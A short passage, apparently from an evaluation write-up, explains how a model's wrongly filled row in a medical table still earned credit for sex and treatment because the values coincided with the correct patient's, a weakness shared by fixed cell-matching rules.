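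A cell can also match by coincidence. In another medical table, Claude Opus 4.6 filled two rows with details of the same patient. Neither row should have described that patient, but one still got credit for sex and treatment because the correct patient had the same values. A fixed rule would have given the same credit, since both cells matched.
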